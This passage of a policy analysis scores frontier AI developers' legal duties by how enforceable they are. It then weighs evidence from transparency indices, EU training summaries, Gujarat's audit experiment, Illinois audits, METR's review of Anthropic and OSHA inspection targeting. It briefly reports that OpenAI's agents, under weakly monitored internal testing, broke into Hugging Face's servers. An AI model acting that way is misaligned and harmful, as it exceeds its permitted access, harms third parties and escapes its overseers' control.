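Each duty gets 0 to 2 points for each of five features, so the highest total is 10. A high total means a developer has strong reasons to comply.

| Feature | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Anyone can see a breach | Outsiders sometimes can, for example when there is a victim | Outsiders can't |
| Provable | A date or a missing item settles the matter | Some terms are open to dispute | Proof depends on judging quality |
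| Penalty | Even a $1 million fine would exceed the cost of complying | Only the European maximum, or a lawsuit, might | No penalty that applies would |
| Complaint | Somebody suffers a personal loss and is likely to know | Watchdogs or occasional victims might complain | Nobody has much reason to |
| Business | The firm would do most of it anyway | The work has some commercial value | It has none, or it hurts |

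The penalty row uses the maximum fine rather than the expected sanction because the first two rows already cover the chance of punishment.

A duty's importance to safety should be rated separately, by considering what would happen if a developer secretly stopped performing that duty for a year but performed the others properly. If this alone would make severe harm more likely, the duty is safety-critical and its importance is high. Its importance is medium if the lapse would mainly slow other people's response to a danger, and low if it would only deprive outsiders of information.

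| Duty | Visible | Provable | Penalty | Complaint | Business | Total | Safety importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Low |
| Publish a report at each release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Low |
| Label AI output | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Low |
| Summarise training content | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Low |
| Justify changes to the framework | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Low |
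| Protect whistleblowers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Medium |
| Report incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Medium |
| Evaluate models well | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | High |
| Monitor after release | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | High |
| Secure model weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | High |
| Follow the framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | High |
| Assess risks from internal use | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | High |

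The five duties with the lowest totals are also the five safety-critical ones. Someone who assigns both sets of scores could produce this match unintentionally, and many of the individual points are debatable. But there is also a reason to expect the match. Outsiders can check whether a firm has published what it must, but they usually can't tell whether it is being careful until something goes wrong. "Low" importance refers only to catastrophes, and an unlabelled deepfake can still seriously harm the person it shows.

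### Two duties in detail

Anyone can check a provider's website for a training summary (2 points), and a provider that hasn't published one has little defence (2 points). Filling in the EU's six-page template costs far less than $1 million, but copyright holders can also learn from an honest summary whose work went into the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Only the maximum European fine comes near that amount (1 point). Writers and publishers have a personal reason to complain if the summary is missing (2 points), and the provider gains no business from publishing it (0 points). The total is 7 points.

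Internal use scores very differently, with a total of 1 point. Companies send the summaries to a state office in confidence, so outsiders can't see a breach (0 points). A missing quarterly summary leaves a gap in the office's files, but the law sets no standard for judging whether a summary is too thin (1 point). In the invented figures used earlier, a proper assessment cost $5 million, more than the $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for a repeat violation (0 points). The cost may be higher still, because an assessment can delay work that depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive on average, and a company would be reluctant to lose that gain for a few weeks. Customers lose nothing when the assessment is missing (0 points), and none pays for it (0 points).

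Charnock and colleagues would probably object to that last zero. They argue that developers benefit from identifying worrying uses because they can then fix them before they lead to an accident or an enforcement action. A point for that would raise the duty's total to 2, which is level with following the framework and still the lowest score.

### If one feature is left out

Equal weights are arbitrary, so the next table shows how much the order of the duties depends on any one feature. Each column gives the duties' totals without the feature named at the top.

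| Duty | All five | Without visible | Without provable | Without penalty | Without complaint | Without business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Publish a report at each release | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Label AI output | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Summarise training content | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Justify changes to the framework | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
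| Protect whistleblowers | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Report incidents | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluate models well | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitor after release | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Follow the framework | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Assess risks from internal use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order changes within the groups but hardly at all between them. None of the five safety-critical duties ranks above incident reporting, although some tie with it. In two columns, whistleblower protection ties with the duty to justify changes.

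Adding points also applies the theory only loosely, because in the theory the chance of punishment multiplies the fine. Multiplying the scores for visibility, proof and penalty gives 8 for a framework or release report, 4 for a label, training summary or justification, and 1 for whistleblower protection and incident reporting. All five safety-critical duties get zero, because a large fine adds nothing if nobody could detect or prove the breach.

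### Security of model weights

The score for weight security depends more on a single feature than the score for any other duty. Two of its 3 points come from the weights being valuable property, and without those two points it would tie with internal use for last place.

Developers have a business reason to protect their model weights, but it justifies only some of the precautions worth taking. Suppose stolen weights would cost the developer $500 million and the public $10 billion (invented figures), and a set of precautions would cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The precautions are worth $5 million a year to the developer and another $100 million to everybody else, so the developer will buy them for $2 million a year but not for $20 million. Firms are therefore fairly unlikely to neglect ordinary precautions against criminals and rivals. The expensive extra layers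 needed to stop, say, a foreign intelligence service are among the precautions they are most likely to neglect.

The public record can't confirm this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, leaves out spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. Its reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its safety framework to security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation. That is evidence of a sensible plan, but it doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal.

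### The missing training summaries

The duty to publish a training summary applied to new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission released the template. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The duty scored 7 out of 10, so it should have been one of those that developers performed best.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first looked for training content summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They checked search engines, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports, and found none. They then widened the search and by 20 January 2026 had found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template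 but wasn't labelled as a summary.

The small developers wrote good summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points of detail, and the Swiss summary got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people trying to enforce their rights. Microsoft's got 33% and 25%. Where the template asked about data collected from the web, Microsoft answered that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

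A lack of new models is unlikely to explain the gap, since OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google launched Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies described their training data only very briefly in the documents that accompanied the models. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026) argued instead that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

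Later counts fit that explanation. By mid-2026, Maynard's dataset of the summaries covered eleven models from seven providers, which by then included Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin and keeps a running list in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

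| Date | Summaries found | Large providers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 4, plus Microsoft's unlabelled document | None of the six |
| Mid-2026, before enforcement | 11 models covered | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began | 39 | All six |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | All six |

The counts aren't strictly comparable. Maynard's count leaves out Bria AI, which had published a summary by January, so that search was incomplete. The later totals also include new models and documents that were hard to find. The lab's researchers said they found some by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. Still, better searching can't easily explain how six large providers went from no summaries to at least one each within seven months, just as fines became possible.

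The ranking therefore got this duty wrong, because none of the five features covers whether an authority can impose penalties yet. Before August 2026, visibility, proof and the size of the fine could not deter a provider. Without the points for those three, the training summary scores 2 out of 10, the same as following a framework. Similarly, employers' missing audits under New York City's hiring-algorithm law were easy to notice, but the city did almost nothing about them.

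A missing date doesn't fully explain the delay. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published descriptions of their training data under California's separate law by 22 January 2026. They were therefore able to write such a document on time. California's law requires only a "high-level summary", and both companies kept to general descriptions. The European template requires more, including the web domains a company has crawled. The companies may have delayed because it was safe to do so, because the details could help someone sue them, or for both reasons.

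Enforcement seems to have determined when providers published their summaries, but the contents suggest that fear of lawsuits kept them vague. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not the version they used, so a writer couldn't check whether a particular page was in it. None of the summaries mentioned data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits. The lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations".

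By December, the lab had given all six large providers C+ or C for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. It also listed 46 models that it believed lacked a required summary, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The list had 20 models in August, but the increase doesn't show that compliance was getting worse, because developers kept releasing models and the lab had decided to count closely related models separately. Providers may disagree with the lab about which models need a new summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the company could avoid writing another for some time.

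Adding a factor after seeing the result makes any ranking fit better, so the importance of the start date needs to be tested on new evidence. New York's law will provide a test when it takes effect in January 2027. If the start date matters as much as it seems to, developers that California's law doesn't already push to publish will publish around then and not much earlier.

### What companies disclose about their models

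The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, is an older test that covers more of the list. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to a model's economic effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

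Part of the fall in scores comes from the team making its indicators harder and adding companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But most companies assessed in both years also scored lower. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published how much computation and energy its training took, but a year later it no longer did.

Companies said the least about training data, training computation, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. The lack of information about training data is consistent with the failure to provide training summaries. The lack of information about use after release would also be expected if monitoring is a duty firms are likely to neglect, but this is weak evidence because a company may monitor its users carefully without disclosing what it finds.

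The results on evaluations fit the ranking better. Most companies published many test results for their main models. Far fewer explained their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model can score well because it has already seen the answers, so readers who don't know the overlap can't tell how much a high score means. Developers thus do the visible part of the duty by publishing results, but omit much of what readers need to judge the quality of the evaluations.

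The index also supports including business value among the five features. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other companies, whose purchasing departments presumably ask for documents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking near the bottom but have no incentive to score much higher. A firm doing compliance triage would aim for about the same position. However, most of the 100 items weren't legal duties at the time of scoring, so the index measures what companies choose to reveal more than what they neglect.

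### Safety promises under competition

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers more than disclosure. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led nearly every subject, but their grades varied greatly between subjects. They got B+, B- and B- respectively for sharing information, and D+, D+ and D for preparing to control far more capable models. Nobody yet knows how to prepare for that well, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, but it matches the expectation that they will be better at producing documents than at doing the work the documents describe.

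Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute noted that they had added detail to these as legal deadlines approached. This matches the prediction for the top of the ranking, but it was easy to predict because most had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. The other four were Mistral and three Chinese companies. It is unclear whether California's law required a framework from any of them without knowing their training computation and revenue.

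The evidence on the most exposed duties is thinner but mostly fits the expected pattern. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers collected this statement a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other companies' silence doesn't show whether they were more or less careful.

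Reviewers also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none had run a human uplift trial on the main model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare people who have access to the model with people who do not, to see whether it helps them do something dangerous. These trials are among the more direct ways to measure how much a model adds to a criminal's abilities, but they take time and need volunteers. Someone reading a release report may not notice that the developer never ran one.

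Under competition, developers have more often publicly changed inconvenient promises in their safety frameworks than quietly broken them, which differs from what the ranking implies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The low score for following a framework correctly reflected the competitive pressure, but a count of breaches would miss most of its effect because a company can't breach a promise it has withdrawn.

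The Midas Project's two complaints of actual breaches by OpenAI remain allegations.

Firms' record on whistleblower protection was middling, about as the ranking predicted. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. The reviewers judged that several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, treated critics worse than their policies promised. They criticised Meta most harshly, for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Some of these cases become public because unhappy employees complain, but many people presumably sign such agreements and say nothing.

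The Future of Life Institute, which chose the reviewers, campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, and the institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' own reports were truthful. The grades are therefore informed opinions about what companies have made public, and they date from before the EU could fine anyone.

### Justifications and incident reports

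The duty to justify changes to a framework scored 6 points, which is fairly safe, and the results are mixed. Zhu compared revisions published before and after SB 53 took effect. Developers' own accounts omitted 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

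The law may require the wrong thing, because a company can persuasively justify changing its framework without listing what it changed. Most developers published some account of their changes, which fits the score, but xAI's failure to do so in June 2026 does not. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new address or version number, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed list of changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

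Incident reporting got 4 points. The ranking may have been too pessimistic about OpenAI, which publicly disclosed an incident that California's law probably didn't require it to report. The low score still seems reasonable for an incident that no outsider would have traced to the company.

### Labels on AI output

Labelling scored as high as any duty, but there is still little evidence on compliance, partly because the EU's marking rule did not cover older systems until 2 December. According to the *AI Safety Index*, Google DeepMind already had strong watermarking (hidden signals in images, sound or text that software can detect) in June, so at least one developer was doing some of this work before it had to.

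More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the Commission's voluntary code on marking AI output by mid-August, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the start of enforcement. OpenAI was combining a signed record attached to the file with a watermark in the content itself, and had recently extended both to audio. It planned to add text later. Signing is easy, however, and the number of signatories doesn't measure how many systems mark their output or how many marks survive when someone crops the picture.

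The score of 8 looks most doubtful for text. Anyone can see that a deepfake video carries no notice, but an ordinary reader can't check a paragraph for a hidden signal without the right software. If developers mark images properly but neglect text, the total for labelling was too high because it combined the two.

When enforcement starts may also matter. National authorities will supervise many of the companies that use AI systems rather than build them. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. So far, a retailer in a country with no working authority runs little risk by leaving off a required label.

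### Why hidden neglect is hard to measure

The tests above cover the visible duties much better than the hidden ones. Suppose that in one year developers omit 30 release reports and skip 30 assessments of internal use (invented figures). If outsiders discover 90% of the missing reports and 5% of the skipped assessments, the public record will contain 27 missing reports and one or two skipped assessments. Even if developers skipped 300 assessments, outsiders would discover only 15, and missing reports would still look like the bigger problem. A count of known breaches can therefore rank the duties in the wrong order.

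The cases that become public are also unusual, because they tend to involve a victim, an employee who speaks out or a company that chose to admit the failure. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed OpenAI's weak monitoring of internal tests because the agents attacked another company's servers. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, people outside the company would probably not have learned about the weak monitoring.

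Researchers face much the same limits as regulators, since they can't grade what they can't observe. The Future of Life Institute built its indicators around practices for which it could find meaningful evidence, Wan and colleagues scored disclosures, and Zhu compared published texts. As a result, even excellent research will provide the most information about the duties that firms already have the strongest reasons to perform.

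The tools firms use to check compliance may have the same bias. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined software that asks a company questions and tells it which parts of the AI Act apply. The tools were fairly good at sorting a system into a legal category, such as prohibited or high-risk, but they covered much less of what the company must keep doing over the system's life. Many stopped where compliance began to require substantial evidence. A small firm that relied on one might not learn that it has monitoring duties, and so might neglect them.

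Even with access to a company's files, an outsider could not always tell whether it had neglected a duty. A short assessment of internal use may mean that the developer barely looked, or that it looked hard and found little. The field has no agreed standard for what a competent assessment of a given model should contain, so two experts could read the same file and disagree about whether the developer had neglected anything.

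The lower half of the ranking is much less secure than the upper half, because it rests mainly on what firms in other industries did when nobody could check, plus a handful of accidents and admissions from a few AI companies. A developer that assessed its internal use thoroughly but regularly forgot its release reports would be good evidence against the ranking. Nobody has yet been able to look for such a case across the industry.

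## Audits, inspections and whistleblowers as ways to expose neglect

Firms that prioritise rules by likelihood of enforcement give most safety-critical duties low priority because outsiders rarely learn of a breach. Auditors, government inspectors and a developer's own employees can see more than the public does, so each could raise the chance of detection. But they may have reasons to stay silent or may look in the wrong place. How much they expose depends heavily on who chooses them, who pays them and what they are allowed to examine.

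### Why auditors please the firms that pay them

In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years (all figures are invented). A critical report would make the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, which costs the auditor $500,000 on average. A falsely favourable report has a 1% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, or $100,000 on average. The falsely favourable report therefore costs the auditor $400,000 less on average, even if nobody offers a bribe. Firms also shop around, so auditors known for leniency win clients from stricter ones.

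A law can change both sides of this calculation. If someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, the $500,000 loss disappears. If an independent team repeats a fifth of the auditor's work without warning and always finds the errors, the expected cost of a false report rises to about $2 million. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made both changes at once.

### The Gujarat experiment

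In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution board. By 2009 hardly anyone trusted these reports. The board thought them inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review. Industry sued to end the audits on the grounds that the board ignored them, but lost. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

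Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them under new rules at random, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
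2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

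Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
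| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. For particles in the air, 73% of their readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat checks. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest auditors. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although its timing was not randomised.

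About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because of cleaner water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the worst polluters could expect a severe penalty once detected.

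The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and two years may have been too short for the colleges to start colluding with auditors. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, benefits of $7,300.

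### Illinois's audits

Illinois's yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. Levi and colleagues say the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

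The table compares these audits with both systems in Gujarat. The Illinois column draws on law firms' summaries and one from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated, often below the cost of the work | Flat, above the average cost | Negotiated, but independent of the result |
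| Repeat checks | None | 20% of readings | None mentioned |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | None mentioned |
| Standard | Legal limits on pollution | Legal limits on pollution | Mainly the developer's own safety framework |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the pollution board | The plant and the pollution board | The developer, the emergency management agency and the attorney general; the public gets a summary |

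On most of these features, Illinois resembles Gujarat's old system, which failed. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest form of pressure, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors misreported on a large scale even though they needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report.

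Illinois has some advantages. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The public summary is due within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring, so journalists can compare developers' results. The few firms able to do this work may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors can encourage better work, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without official oversight.

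Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the act. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limit it to the requirements on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, nobody would audit incident reporting or whistleblower protection. But a framework must address the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, so even a narrow audit would cover the duties that developers are most likely to neglect.

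The standard used in the audit may be a bigger weakness than its scope. Similar plants all face the same pollution limit, but an AI developer is audited against its own framework, so a developer that promises little leaves the auditor little to check. Latham & Watkins describes the auditor's task as deciding whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor could do that by confirming that every required document exists, without judging whether the assessments were competent, which would make the audit another form of symbolic compliance.

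Illinois could adopt more of the Gujarat design without changing what developers must do. The state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers like the one that funds New York's new office, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. Unlike a factory, which changes little in ten days, a developer might update its model between tests, so it would have to keep an unaltered copy for the second team. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such complex settings.

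### How much an auditor should see

An independent auditor can still miss serious neglect if it has to rely on what the company says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
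| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

To move up the levels, auditors would need access to staff, training processes, the inner workings of models, minutes of decisions, and records of how the company allocates computing power. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models used only inside the company, since these can cause harm without reaching a customer. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

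They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and software. An audit report should therefore state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and expire when those conditions are no longer met. New releases and serious incidents should trigger further reviews. By that reasoning, Illinois's annual audit could be out of date for much of the year.

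To stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, the proposal includes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A non-profit body would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that could gain work if governments adopted the plan.

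### METR's review of Anthropic

A review in late 2026 shows what an outsider with good access can find. On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It disclosed some unflattering facts, including an eleven-month gap in the company's safety classifiers (software that screens for dangerous uses) that Anthropic had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report was more reassuring about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic thought the work was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

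Whether progress had doubled mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy set a threshold at that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report, which METR read, was less certain than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording had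 understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

A single figure just under a limit can't show a pattern, though it may recall Gujarat's auditors, and METR found this one in documents that Anthropic had chosen to share. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagrees about the warning signs and considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

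METR published its work on 5 November. The next day, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the project and wrote in a personal capacity. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The filing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's assessment, but it gave investors and the public a clearer statement than the one in August.

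The public could check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That analysis bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. METR was able to publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

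This arrangement resembled the new rules in Gujarat in that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. But Anthropic agreed to the review voluntarily and could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. A review published two weeks earlier had even weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

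Such reviews need scarce experts. METR used two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, mainly on one question at one company. Examining ten questions of similar difficulty at each of ten developers every year would take about 2,750 person-weeks, the work of roughly 60 people. Brundage and colleagues consider the need to train more auditors quickly, without lowering standards, one of the field's most urgent problems. If Illinois has too few experienced auditors in 2028, they will probably just check developers' paperwork quickly.

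### Where to send inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the firm for their income, but they are scarce. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

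The researchers then used machine learning to predict what would have happened if OSHA had inspected different workplaces. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would reduce injuries most, and nearly as many by inspecting those likely to have the most injuries in future. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' summary in The Regulatory Review, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget. These figures are predictions, since OSHA has not tried either method on that scale.

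OSHA tended to inspect workplaces with many past injuries. An article for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, points out that this sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses dangerous ones that under-report injuries or have been lucky so far. An AI regulator that chose developers by their reported incidents would make the same mistake. The invented figures below show how three ways of choosing whom to inspect can select three different companies.

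| Developer | Incidents reported last year | Expected harm without inspection | Reduction from inspection | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |

Suppose a regulator can inspect only one of three firms. Firm A has reported the most problems, though it may just be the most honest. Firm B has the highest expected harm. Firm C has reported nothing, perhaps because it isn't looking for problems, and would improve a great deal if inspected. A regulator that goes by past reports would inspect A, and one that goes by expected harm would inspect B, but inspecting C would bring the greatest benefit.

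There are too few frontier developers to train a prediction model like OSHA's, so officials would have to estimate these figures by judgement. The article for the Center for Progressive Reform suggests some possible warning signs, including financial trouble and breaches of other rules. If breaches of other rules are a warning sign in AI too, a developer that neglects a visible duty, such as publishing a training summary or justifying a change to its framework, may also be neglecting work that outsiders cannot see. No one has tested this for AI companies. Of the authorities that enforce these laws, only the EU's AI Office has inspection powers it could use to follow up on such signs.

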